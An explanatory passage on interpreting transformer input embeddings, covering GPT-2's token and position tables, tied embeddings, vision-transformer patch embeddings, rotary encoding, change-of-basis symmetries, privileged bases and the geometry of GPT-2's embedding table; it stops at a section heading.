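# Interpreting the Input Embeddings of Transformers: Tokens, Positions and Image Patches

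## The vectors a transformer starts from

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image models. It computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so a text or picture has to be converted into a set of vectors before the first layer can run. A language model does this with tables of numbers. Training sets every number in them, and no engineer decides what any one number should stand for. Anyone who has the model's weight file can read the tables without running the model, but it is less clear whether they contain anything a person could understand.

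GPT-2 small, the smallest of four language models OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its weights are public, its input stage is simple, and much of the research on input vectors has used it. It is tiny and old by today's standards.

### Tokens and the embedding matrix

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token is a word, a word piece or a single byte from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues built this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into new entries, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several pieces. The plain algorithm wasted entries on variants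 such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the researchers forbade merges between different categories of character, such as letters and punctuation, with an exception for spaces.

Because of that exception, a space belongs to the token that follows it. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" at the very start of a text is token 15496, while "Hello" with a space in front is token 18435. These are separate vocabulary entries, and their numbers don't show that they are the same word, so a model that treats them alike must have learned to do so.

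Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs the phrase "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through GPT-2 small. With a space before the first word, the tokenizer returns ten numbers: 14862, 318, 616, 25949, 11, 523, 616, 2802, 318, 607. The comma has its own number (11), and the repeated words "is" and "my" get the same number each time (318 and 616).

The model then looks up each number in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry and, in GPT-2 small, 768 columns. The row is the token embedding. In mathematical terms the lookup is a matrix multiplication. Write token $t$ as a one-hot vector $o_t$, which has 50,257 coordinates, all of them 0 except for a 1 in place $t$. Then

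$$e_t = o_t W_E,$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and the product simply copies out row $t$. Software skips the multiplication and fetches the row.

GPT-2 small's token embedding table holds 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 numbers, about 31% of the model's 124,439,808 parameters. These numbers start out random, so any structure in the table comes from training. A copy of OpenAI's code hosted on DagsHub draws them with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives each row a length of about 0.55. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) reports an average length of 3.96 in the trained model.

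A token embedding does not depend on context. Both copies of "is" in the phrase fetch the same row, and "bank" fetches the same row in texts about rivers and texts about loans. This limits what the row can express, but it also makes the table attractive to study. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) points out that embedding matrices consist of weights, not activations (the temporary values a model computes for one input), so a relation found among the rows applies to every text the model processes. A researcher who studies activations has to choose sample texts first, and the choice affects the result.

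### Adding a position vector

Attention, the step that lets one part of a text influence another, compares vectors with little regard to where they stand. Without some further signal a transformer would have trouble telling "my aunt's mother" from "my mother's aunt". The original transformer of 2017 added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token embedding. GPT-2 instead has a second learned table, with one position vector for each of the 1,024 places a text can occupy, and so 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 more numbers. (The rows of this table turn out to lie along a regular curve.) The vector that enters the first layer at place $i$ is

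$$h_i = W_E[t_i] + W_P[i],$$

the row for the token plus the row for the place. Counting from zero, the two copies of "my" stand at places 2 and 6. They share a token embedding and differ by exactly $W_P[6] - W_P[2]$.

Calvin University's demonstration lists the vocabulary entries whose embeddings best match the vector for "Alice", before and after the position vector is added. The first list includes "Wonderland", "Ellen" and "Eleanor". In the second, "Alice" still comes first, but unrelated entries such as "ignty" and "wcsstore" replace most of the rest. The lists for "mother" and "is" hardly change. So the position vector can disturb such comparisons, and it does so badly at the first position in the text. The model receives only the sum of the two vectors, 768 numbers per position, so it can tell token from position only to the extent that the two embedding tables vary along different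 directions.

### What the layers do with the sum

The sum $h_i$ is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back in, so the token embedding stays in the sum to the end unless some layer adds its negative.

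GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention layer moves information between positions. It computes a query and a key from the stream at each position, takes the dot product of each query with the keys at its own and earlier positions, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average vectors called values, which are also computed from the stream. At "her" in the sample phrase, an attention layer can bring in information from "aunt" or "mother". An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, usually four times the width of the stream, applies a non-linear function to every number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original length.

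Before the stream enters either kind of layer, a normalisation layer rescales it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. Both remove the overall length of the incoming vector. In GPT-2, the length of a token embedding therefore matters at the first layer only relative to the position vector added to it. The longer the token embedding, the smaller the share of position in the layer's input.

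After the last block and one more normalisation, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into predictions of the next token. The matrix has a row for every vocabulary entry, and an entry's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector. At "her", the last position in the phrase, the model produces 50,257 scores for the eleventh token.

Because the layers read and write through matrices, the individual coordinates of the stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues, who set normalisation aside for simplicity, note that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 412th number of a token embedding, for example, probably doesn't stand for anything by itself. Distances, angles and directions are more likely to be meaningful, since they survive a rotation.

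### Tied embeddings

GPT-2 small uses the same 50,257 by 768 matrix for embedding and unembedding. Calvin University compares the two entry by entry and finds them identical. Such embeddings are called tied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the practice to Press and Wolf in 2017 and reports that it remains standard in many small and medium models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep two separate matrices. Models differ because tying saves proportionally more parameters in a small model. A second matrix would add 38.6 million parameters to GPT-2 small, nearly a third of its size, but would be a small fraction of a very large model.

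Tying matters for interpretation because the same row then represents a token as both input and output. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best predict each token from the one before, so "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama". Separate matrices allow that score to differ from the one "Obama" gives to "Barack". With tied matrices, each score is the dot product of two rows of the same table, so the two scores are always equal. The layers of a tied model have to produce any difference between them.

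When a model uses the same matrix for input and output, the output role shapes it more. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) found that tied matrices are closer to the output matrices of untied models than to their input matrices. They attribute this to early training, when gradients from the output side dominate. GPT-2 ties its matrices, so its embedding table is an uncertain guide to what the first layer needs. "Niece" may sit near "aunt" because the early layers handle the two words alike, or because they tend to fit the same gap in a sentence.

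### The image case

A vision transformer starts from image patches instead of tokens from a vocabulary. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats tokens. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel flattens into a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix $E$ to get the patch embedding. The stream in ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's models, also happens to have a width of 768, so $E$ is square for patches of this size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The model puts one extra learned vector in front of the patch embeddings and adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 vectors. It classifies the image from the final state of the extra vector.

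Text and image embeddings are both produced by multiplying a list of numbers by a learned matrix. In text the list is one-hot, so the result is always one of the matrix's 50,257 rows, and a researcher can examine all of them. In images the list holds the patch's pixel values. No token lies halfway between "aunt" and "mother", but the average of two patches is itself a patch, and its embedding is the average of theirs. There are too many possible patches to list all their embeddings, but a researcher can still inspect $E$ itself. Each column of $E$ is a filter, a set of 768 pixel weights that produces one coordinate of the embedding and can be drawn as a small picture.

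The position vectors of a vision transformer initially contain no information about the grid of patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues number the patches in a single sequence, and the model has to learn from its training images that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

### Rotary encoding

Most recent language models have no table of position vectors and add nothing to the token embedding at the input. They use rotary encoding, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. *LeRoPE* (2026) calls it the standard choice for modern language models, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) lists the LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek families among its users. Each attention layer groups the coordinates of its queries and keys into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It turns the query at place $m$ by an angle $m\theta$ and the key at place $n$ by $n\theta$. If both tokens move ten places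 along, both vectors turn by the same extra angle, so the angle between them and their dot product stay the same. For a given query and key, the attention score therefore depends only on the distance $m - n$. Each pair of coordinates has its own $\theta$, from one radian per place down to roughly a ten-thousandth of that, so the angle changes noticeably over short distances in some pairs and only over long distances in others.

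In 2021, the research group EleutherAI tested rotary encoding by training small models that differed only in how they handled position. Validation loss (the average prediction error on unseen text; lower is better) was 2.76 with rotary encoding and 2.81 with learned position vectors. Rotary encoding usually takes its angles from a formula, so it has no learned numbers to interpret. Its main rival, ALiBi, subtracts a distance penalty from the attention scores and has no table of position vectors either. BLOOM and MPT use ALiBi, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

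This has two consequences for the study of input vectors. First, research on learned position vectors is about GPT-2, BERT and their contemporaries, and about vision transformers of the original design. Second, the residual stream in a rotary model starts as the token's row of the embedding matrix, with no position vector added, so both copies of "my" enter the first layer as the same vector.

### Comparing vectors

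The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results; for (1, 2) and (3, 1) it is 5. It grows when the vectors point the same way and also when either is long, so a long embedding can look like a close match for everything. Cosine similarity removes the lengths:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

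Cosine similarities between token embeddings should be compared with a baseline. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within 0.04 of 0. But Luisto compared every pair of rows in GPT-2 small's embedding table and found an average of 0.27, with half of all pairs between 0.23 and 0.30. Unrelated tokens are already somewhat similar because all the embeddings point partly in the same direction, so a similarity of 0.3 between two GPT-2 tokens is not evidence that they are related. The average is 0.53 in DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, and 0.02 in RoBERTa's base model, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

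Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If the vectors form a cigar-shaped cloud, the first principal component runs along the length of the cigar. Elhage and colleagues applied the method to token embeddings and found that in wide models most of the variation falls into a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the others free for later layers to write to.

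A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict one property from the vectors, then tests on vectors held back from training. For instance, a probe for capital letters would take the 768 numbers of a token embedding and predict whether the token begins with a capital.

All of these tools need only the weight file and, for a probe, some labels. They don't use the first attention layer's query, key and value matrices, which determine which differences between input vectors can affect its output. The layer may project away a direction that accounts for much of the variance in a principal component analysis and amplify one that accounts for little. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can say about these vectors before explaining the first layer that uses them.

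## What it could mean for an embedding to have a meaning

Suppose a researcher claims to have found kinship in a model's token embeddings. The claim could be about a coordinate, for example that one column of the embedding matrix is high for "aunt", "niece" and "mother" and low for everything else, so it can be named "kinship". It could be about a relation between vectors, such as the kinship words lying close together, or the step from "uncle" to "aunt" being nearly the same as the step from "nephew" to "niece". Or it could be about how the model uses the embeddings. Later layers might process "aunt" as a kinship word, for instance because its embedding activates an MLP neuron that raises the score of "niece".

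Each of these findings can hold without the others. A column can match a property we can name even if every later matrix gives it a weight near zero. A relation can hold across all 768 coordinates even when none of them matches such a property. And the layers can treat two tokens alike even though their embeddings are far apart, if the layers are insensitive to the directions in which the embeddings differ.

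Named coordinates are the most doubtful of the three, because a model can change all its coordinates without changing anything it does.

### The change-of-basis argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that if you multiply every word embedding by a random invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that follow by its inverse, the model behaves identically but the embeddings have completely different coordinates. Applying this argument to a whole transformer requires three premises.

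1. Whatever reads the residual stream multiplies it by a matrix. This holds for the queries, keys and values of an attention layer, for the first matrix of an MLP layer and for the unembedding matrix.
2. Whatever writes to the stream adds a vector to it. This holds for token embeddings, position vectors and the output of each layer.
3. Normalisation, the only step between the stream and the matrices that read it, gives the same result whether a rotation comes before it or after it.

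Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means that $QQ^\top = I$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the space, and its transpose undoes it. Now change every weight that touches the stream:

$$W_E \to W_E Q, \qquad W_P \to W_P Q, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}} Q, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{in}}.$$

The stream used to start as $h$ and now starts as $hQ$. The first layer reads $hQ\,Q^\top W_{\text{in}} = hW_{\text{in}}$, the same as before, so its attention weights and neuron activations don't change. If it used to add a vector $z$ to the stream, it now adds $zQ$, and the stream becomes $(h+z)Q$. Every later layer cancels $Q$ in the same way. The unembedding matrix also cancels $Q$, so the output scores don't change.

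The two weight files therefore differ in nearly every cell but produce the same behaviour on every input. If the 40th column represents kinship in one file, it will generally represent nothing in particular in the other, so behaviour alone cannot determine what a coordinate means. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same cancellation to prove a limit on what an outsider can recover of a model's weights from its outputs.

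Engineers apply such rotations to real models. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates a language model's stream before deleting rows and columns to make the model smaller, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates it to remove extreme values before storing the numbers in four bits each. The argument also applies to images. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies one rotation to a vision transformer's patch embeddings, position vectors and extra classification vector, and the final classifier undoes the rotation.

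### Three tokens in two dimensions

A toy model with a two-dimensional stream and three tokens shows the cancellation in numbers. The table gives each token's embedding in its original form, after a rotation, and after a stretch that multiplies the second coordinate by 3.

| Token | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| aunt | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (2, 3) |
| uncle | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −3) |
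| teapot | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−1, 0) |

In the original the coordinates practically label themselves. The first separates relatives from teapots and the second separates "aunt" from "uncle", so "family" and "female" would do as names. The rotation, by about 53 degrees, uses

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and it spoils both names. "Uncle" now has a first coordinate of 2 and "aunt" only 0.4, while the second coordinate mixes family with gender.

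Suppose a neuron in the first layer detects female words. It applies the weights (0, 1) to the original embeddings and computes 1 for "aunt", −1 for "uncle" and 0 for "teapot". Multiplying these weights by $Q^\top$ gives (−0.8, 0.6). For the rotated "aunt", the neuron computes 0.4 × (−0.8) + 2.2 × 0.6 = 1, and the other two tokens still give −1 and 0. If the neuron originally added (0, 3) to the stream for "aunt", it now adds (−2.4, 1.8). The sum of the embedding and the neuron's output was (2, 4) and is now (−2, 4), which is (2, 4) rotated by $Q$.

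The female direction is still there after the rotation. It used to lie along an axis and now it doesn't.

### Which changes of basis a model allows

Without normalisation, the third premise is unnecessary, and the argument works for any invertible matrix $A$, with $A^{-1}$ in place of $Q^\top$. The stretch in the table is one example. With weights (0, ⅓), the neuron again computes 1, −1 and 0 from the stretched embeddings.

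Normalisation rules out the stretch because it divides each vector by its length. Stretching increases the length of "aunt" from √5 to √13 but leaves the length of "teapot" at 1. After normalisation, the first coordinate of "aunt" is 62% of what it would be without the stretch, while that of "teapot" is unchanged. No fixed matrix in the next layer can correct this, because different tokens would need different corrections. The next layer can still undo a rotation, which doesn't change any vector's length.

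Tied embeddings also rule out the stretch, even in a model without normalisation. If the embedding matrix $W_E$ becomes $W_E A$, the unembedding matrix $W_E^\top$ must become $A^{-1}W_E^\top$. These are still transposes of each other only if $A^{-1} = A^\top$, so $A$ has to be orthogonal.

The third premise fails as stated because of the gain, the learned scale on each coordinate. In the toy model, a gain of 3 on the second coordinate amplifies "female" before the rotation but a mixture of features after it. However, a weight matrix always follows the gain, so one can multiply the gain into that matrix and set the gain to 1. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and allows every rotation. *QuaRot* does this before it rotates.

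LayerNorm needs one more repair, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. That removes whatever part of the vector lies along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation would move that part elsewhere. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes the subtraction as multiplication by a fixed matrix,

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $D$ is the width of the stream. The matrices that write to the stream can absorb $M$, and what remains is RMSNorm. For GPT-2 this means that one could subtract from each token embedding the average of its own 768 numbers, and as an input the token would have exactly the same effect.

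*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) identifies which coordinate changes preserve a model's behaviour when the gains are left in place. Coordinates can be reordered with either RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm also allows the sign of any coordinate to be flipped, so coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that behaves identically, while LayerNorm only allows all the signs to be flipped together. More general rotations would need coordinates with identical gains at every normalisation layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. Random changes of the permitted kind altered the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which is not permitted with LayerNorm, altered them by 105.8.

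### What survives a change of basis

A rotation preserves lengths, distances, dot products and angles. In the toy model, "aunt" and "uncle" are 2 apart with a cosine similarity of 0.6, both before and after the rotation. The stretch increases the distance to 6 and lowers the cosine similarity to −0.38. The two words now look dissimilar, although without normalisation the model would behave exactly as before.

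Older word embeddings, which come from models much simpler than a transformer, have this problem. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) analyses a kind in which the probability that two words occur together depends only on the dot product of two vectors, one from each of two tables. Multiplying one table by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves every probability unchanged. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) concludes that two sets of embeddings can fit the training objective equally well but score differently on tests that use cosine similarity, because the cosines depend partly on an arbitrary choice of matrix. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that such choices don't affect.

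In a transformer, normalisation restricts the permitted changes to rotations (plus the shift along the all-ones direction that LayerNorm ignores), so the cosine between two token embeddings is a definite property of the model. But whether the model uses that cosine depends on the first layer's query and key matrices.

Even a general invertible linear map preserves some relations between embeddings. If the step from "uncle" to "aunt" equals the step from "nephew" to "niece", the two steps stay equal after the map. A plane that separates capitalised tokens from the rest becomes another plane that separates them, so a linear probe could do equally well, although training that penalises large weights might produce a different probe. Principal components are not preserved, because a suitable stretch gives every direction the same variance and leaves no direction to rank first.

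How later layers use a token stays the same under every permitted change of basis. Elhage and colleagues multiply the embedding matrix by an MLP neuron's input weights to find how strongly each token directly excites or inhibits the neuron. Any permitted change of basis cancels in that product. However, the product requires a matrix from a later layer, so it cannot be computed from the embedding table alone.

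### Whether training singles out coordinates

The change-of-basis argument is about the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the coordinates in a released weight file are arbitrary. Training could have favoured some of the equivalent files over others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis privileged if something about the model makes features more likely to line up with the coordinates. An MLP layer has a privileged basis because it applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give word embeddings and the residual stream as examples of representations that don't have one.

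Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested that view of the stream and found it wrong for trained models. In a 200-million-parameter model with a stream 1,280 wide, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution and have a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors, so the extreme values depended on the model's original coordinates.

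The extreme values remained, and were if anything slightly more pronounced, when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced LayerNorm with a version that keeps a single scale for the whole vector and subtracts no mean. LayerNorm had been the most obvious possible cause, because its gain and mean subtraction both depend on the choice of coordinates. They then randomly rotated all the weights of a trained model. This barely changed its loss, so the model did not need its original coordinates to work.

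In their last experiment, they placed a fixed rotation between the coordinates of the stream and those in which the layers compute, and kept it there throughout training. The model learned just as well. The kurtosis fell to about 3 in the stream but stayed high in the coordinates the layers used. When every read and write had its own rotation, the high kurtosis almost disappeared there too. These results led them to suspect that Adam, the optimiser that trains most transformers, causes the high kurtosis, though they don't claim to have proved it.

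Adam could have this effect because it scales each weight's update using that weight's own past gradients. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam steps along (1, 1), because it divides each number by its own size. Plain gradient descent would step along the gradient in any coordinates. In rotated coordinates the same gradient could be (5, 0), and then Adam would step along it too. Adam's training path therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

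In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus followed up by comparing Adam with gradient descent on a model of 12 million parameters. Caples explains that gradient descent treats all directions alike, so a model trained with it would align with its coordinates only if it happened to start out that way. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the weights themselves. This needn't conflict with the 2023 finding that rotated models learned normally, because Adam still worked in the layers' usual coordinates in those models.

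The 2023 experiments are only indirect evidence about token embeddings, because they measured activations inside the model, where the extreme values grew from layer to layer. But token embeddings feed into the same residual stream and are trained with the same optimiser, so a few columns of the embedding table may well be special. One candidate is coordinate 138 in GPT-2 small, which tends to be higher for common tokens.

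Training probably lines up only a few features with individual coordinates. If it lined up most of them, the coordinates of two separately trained models should match after a reordering and some sign flips. Sweeney tested this on Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 and on two versions of TinyLlama, and found no such matching that held for the residual stream as a whole. Between 0.5% and 3.1% of the coordinates had a stable match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares separately trained small models, the largest with 70 million parameters, and reports that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. In Sweeney's tests, models fine-tuned from the same base kept at least 96% of their coordinates in place, so a label for a coordinate can be reused in a model's fine-tuned versions but usually not in a model trained from scratch.

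### Training coordinates to be nameable

The argument does not rule out choosing the basis in advance and training the model so that its coordinates have names. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues did this in *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026) with a small BERT-style model, which learns to fill in masked words. The model had a vocabulary of 2,000 whole words, token embeddings of 256 numbers and two transformer blocks.

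They first made every number in the embedding matrix non-negative, by passing it through a smooth function that never goes below zero. This already restricts rotation, because rotating a table of non-negative numbers usually makes some of them negative. They then added a term to the training loss that rewards what they call coherence. Write $r_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $M_{ij}$ for its $j$-th number. Coordinate $j$ gives each token the weight

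$$v_i = \frac{M_{ij}^2}{\sum_k M_{kj}^2},$$

so the tokens with the highest values count most. The loss penalises the spread of these tokens around their weighted average $m_j$,

$$\sum_i v_i \,\lVert r_i - m_j \rVert^2,$$

which is small when the tokens that score high on a coordinate lie close together. A matching penalty applies to the coordinates that each token uses. Two more terms keep each token close to the averages of the coordinates on which it scores high, and do the same for coordinates with the roles exchanged.

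To score the result, Gaukstad and colleagues gave the ten highest tokens of each coordinate to a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and asked whether all ten shared a category. An average of 87.6 of the 256 coordinates passed this test over five training runs, while none passed with non-negative embeddings and no coherence term. A second score, which used no AI judge, compared the 20 highest tokens of each coordinate with the best-matching set of 20 nearest neighbours in an ordinary embedding matrix. The average overlap was 45% with the coherence term and 22% without it. The model trained with the coherence term filled in 52.4% of masked words correctly, compared with 52.9% for ordinary embeddings and 53.3% for non-negative ones alone, and an epoch of training took about twice as long.

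The gap between 87.6 and 0 overstates the contrast. The judge was strict, and Gaukstad and colleagues advise treating its counts cautiously. Without the coherence term, one coordinate that failed had "scotland", "australia", "wales", "cardiff" and "ireland" among its ten, along with "moving" and "located". The names are also less specific than the count suggests. Of the 81 nameable coordinates in the first run, 11 stand for numbers and 8 for years, and the name "years" doesn't distinguish those eight from one another. The model is also tiny, with about eight tokens per coordinate, compared with 65 in GPT-2 small.

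Even so, the experiment shows that training can produce named coordinates if the loss is designed to encourage them. (Fixed binary codes are a blunter method, in which a person chooses every coordinate before training starts.) The experiment doesn't show that the layers use the named coordinates separately. The matrices that read the embeddings can still mix "years" with "kinship", and one could still rotate the finished model without changing a prediction.

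### A model with no layers

In one kind of model the embeddings do settle how the model uses a token. Take the transformer with no layers again, leave out positions and normalisation, and the score that token $t$ gives to token $v$ as its successor is one entry of a single matrix,

$$S = W_E W_U^\top, \qquad P(v \mid t) = \frac{e^{S_{tv}}}{\sum_u e^{S_{tu}}},$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best such a model can do is to make $S$ approximate the logarithms of the next-token frequencies. It cannot match them all exactly, because with a 768-dimensional stream $S$ has rank at most 768 and would need to describe 50,257 tokens.

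Here the use of a token is its row of $S$. Two tokens with equal rows are interchangeable as inputs, even if their embeddings differ. A change of basis can change every number in $W_E$ without changing $S$. The model's output probabilities determine each row of $S$ only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every entry in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged. But $S$ is the product of $W_E$ and another table, so $W_E$ alone doesn't determine what any token predicts.

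Tying the embeddings gives $S = W_E W_E^\top$, which needs only one table but rules out most of the matrices $S$ could otherwise be. In the toy model, the scores for the token after "aunt" are then 5 for "aunt", 3 for "uncle" and −2 for "teapot", so the most likely successor of "aunt" is another "aunt". If all embeddings had the same length, every token's most likely successor would be itself.

Because $S$ is symmetric, "Barack" and "Obama" have equal scores for each other, and the model also cannot capture word order. $P(\text{Obama} \mid \text{Barack})$ and $P(\text{Barack} \mid \text{Obama})$ can still differ, because each row has its own total in the denominator. But in a long text generated by the model, the share of "Barack" is proportional to its row total. Multiplying that share by $P(\text{Obama} \mid \text{Barack})$ cancels the total and leaves a value proportional to $e^{S_{tv}}$,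 which is the same in both directions. "Obama Barack" would therefore appear as often as "Barack Obama". This is true for any tied embeddings, so a tied matrix cannot by itself represent the next-token statistics of English.

The same product appears in deeper transformers as the direct path along the stream from a token embedding to the unembedding, bypassing every layer. Elhage and colleagues describe its content there as a kind of residual, since the layers predict much of what follows a token and the direct path adds the rest. The content of the direct path therefore depends on what the layers already predict.

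## Named directions and clusters among token embeddings

Rotating an embedding table changes its coordinates but preserves the angles and distances between its vectors, so researchers trying to find meaning in the table usually look for directions, neighbourhoods or clusters.

A direction is a vector $d$ of length 1. Every token has a score on it, the dot product $e_t \cdot d$, and the direction earns a name if these scores follow some property of the tokens. One way to find candidates is principal component analysis, which leaves a person to look for a property that fits each component. The other way is to start from the property and subtract. "Aunt" minus "uncle" gives a difference vector that may point from male to female. The average over several such pairs, a word-pair axis, depends less on the quirks of any one pair. (Not every property suits an axis: the months tend to lie on a circle.)

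The neighbourhood of a token is either the $n$ tokens with the highest cosine similarity to it or all the tokens within some distance $r$. The first definition always gives $n$ tokens, even if none of them is closely related to the original token.

A cluster is one group in a division of the whole table, and the usual way to divide it is k-means. The researcher picks a number of groups $k$. The algorithm places $k$ provisional centres, assigns every token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each round lowers the value of

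$$\sum_t \lVert e_t - \mu_{c(t)} \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_{c(t)}$ is the centre of token $t$'s group. K-means returns $k$ groups from any table, including one filled with random numbers, so someone has to check whether the groups correspond to anything. (A clustering of this kind led to "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best known of the glitch tokens.)

### The largest patterns in GPT-2's table

GPT-2 small's embeddings lie well to one side of the origin. The average cosine of 0.27 that Luisto found between pairs of tokens gives a measure of how far. Scale every embedding to length 1 and call the results $u_t$. Then

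$$\Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_t u_t \Big\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{N^2}\sum_{s,t} u_s \cdot u_t,$$

and the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs. The average of the $u_t$ therefore has a length of about √0.27, or 0.52. For 50,257 random directions it would be about 0.004.

The same offset dominates a singular value decomposition of the table, which is principal component analysis without first subtracting the average. The first direction is almost exactly that of the centroid, the average of all token embeddings, and every token's score on it has the same sign, so it mostly describes where the whole cloud lies. The second and third directions separate tokens with a leading space from those without one. A plausible reason this division is so prominent is that a model that predicts text piece by piece has to predict whether the next piece starts a new word.

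The embeddings in the two groups also differ in length, because the step from the spaced group to the unspaced one points partly along the centroid. If one removes all of GPT-2's layers and predicts the next token with the tied table alone, most tokens predict themselves, but this difference in length makes some tokens with a leading space predict the same word without the space. For example, if the spaced version has length 3.5, the unspaced version has length 4.2, and their cosine is 0.9, the spaced token's score for itself is 3.5² = 12.25, while its score for the unspaced version is 3.5 × 4.2 × 0.9 = 13.23. Other exceptions involve scraps of web code and similar text, many from a clump of tokens that GPT-2 probably hardly ever saw in training.

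Most of the centroid's 768 coordinates, each an average over the vocabulary, are close to zero, but a few are large. Token embeddings vary little in those few coordinates, which are mostly the ones where the position vectors vary strongly. This low variation makes sense because it helps keep token and position information separate. A large constant doesn't help separate them, so the purpose of the large averages is unclear.

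### Three candidates for a frequency feature

Common and rare tokens differ systematically in more than one way in GPT-2 small's embedding table. Coordinate 138 tends to be higher for tokens that occur often in web text and for tokens with low IDs, which byte-pair encoding created early because they were frequent. Common tokens also tend to have shorter embeddings. The centroid direction may track frequency too, because the longest and shortest embeddings tend to have extreme scores on it and coordinate 138 contributes heavily to it. All three measures correlate with one another, but coordinate 138 and length correlate only somewhat, so at least one of those two must reflect something besides frequency.

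Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, sorted GPT-2's whole-word tokens into bins by embedding length and computed each bin's average self-information. Self-information is $-\log_2$ of a token's frequency, so it is high for rare words. A straight line accounts for 95% of the variance between bins. Averaging hides the scatter of individual tokens, so length predicts a single token's frequency less well than it predicts the bin averages. The pattern fails in some other models. In RoBERTa-large, a straight line accounts for only 6% of the variance, and in MiniLM, a small model distilled from a larger one, Korun reports that rare words have shorter embeddings.

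Frequency may appear in the table partly because GPT-2 also uses the table for output. Without context, the best estimate of each token's probability is its overall frequency. GPT-2's final normalisation layer adds the same learned offset $b$ to every vector, which gives token $t$ a fixed bonus of $e_t \cdot b$ in every context. If $b$ has a large positive entry at coordinate 138, that entry raises the bonus of common tokens relative to rare ones. The gains in front of many of GPT-2's MLP layers also amplify coordinate 138, which suggests that those layers use it as well, but the table alone doesn't show how.

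### Axes built from opposites

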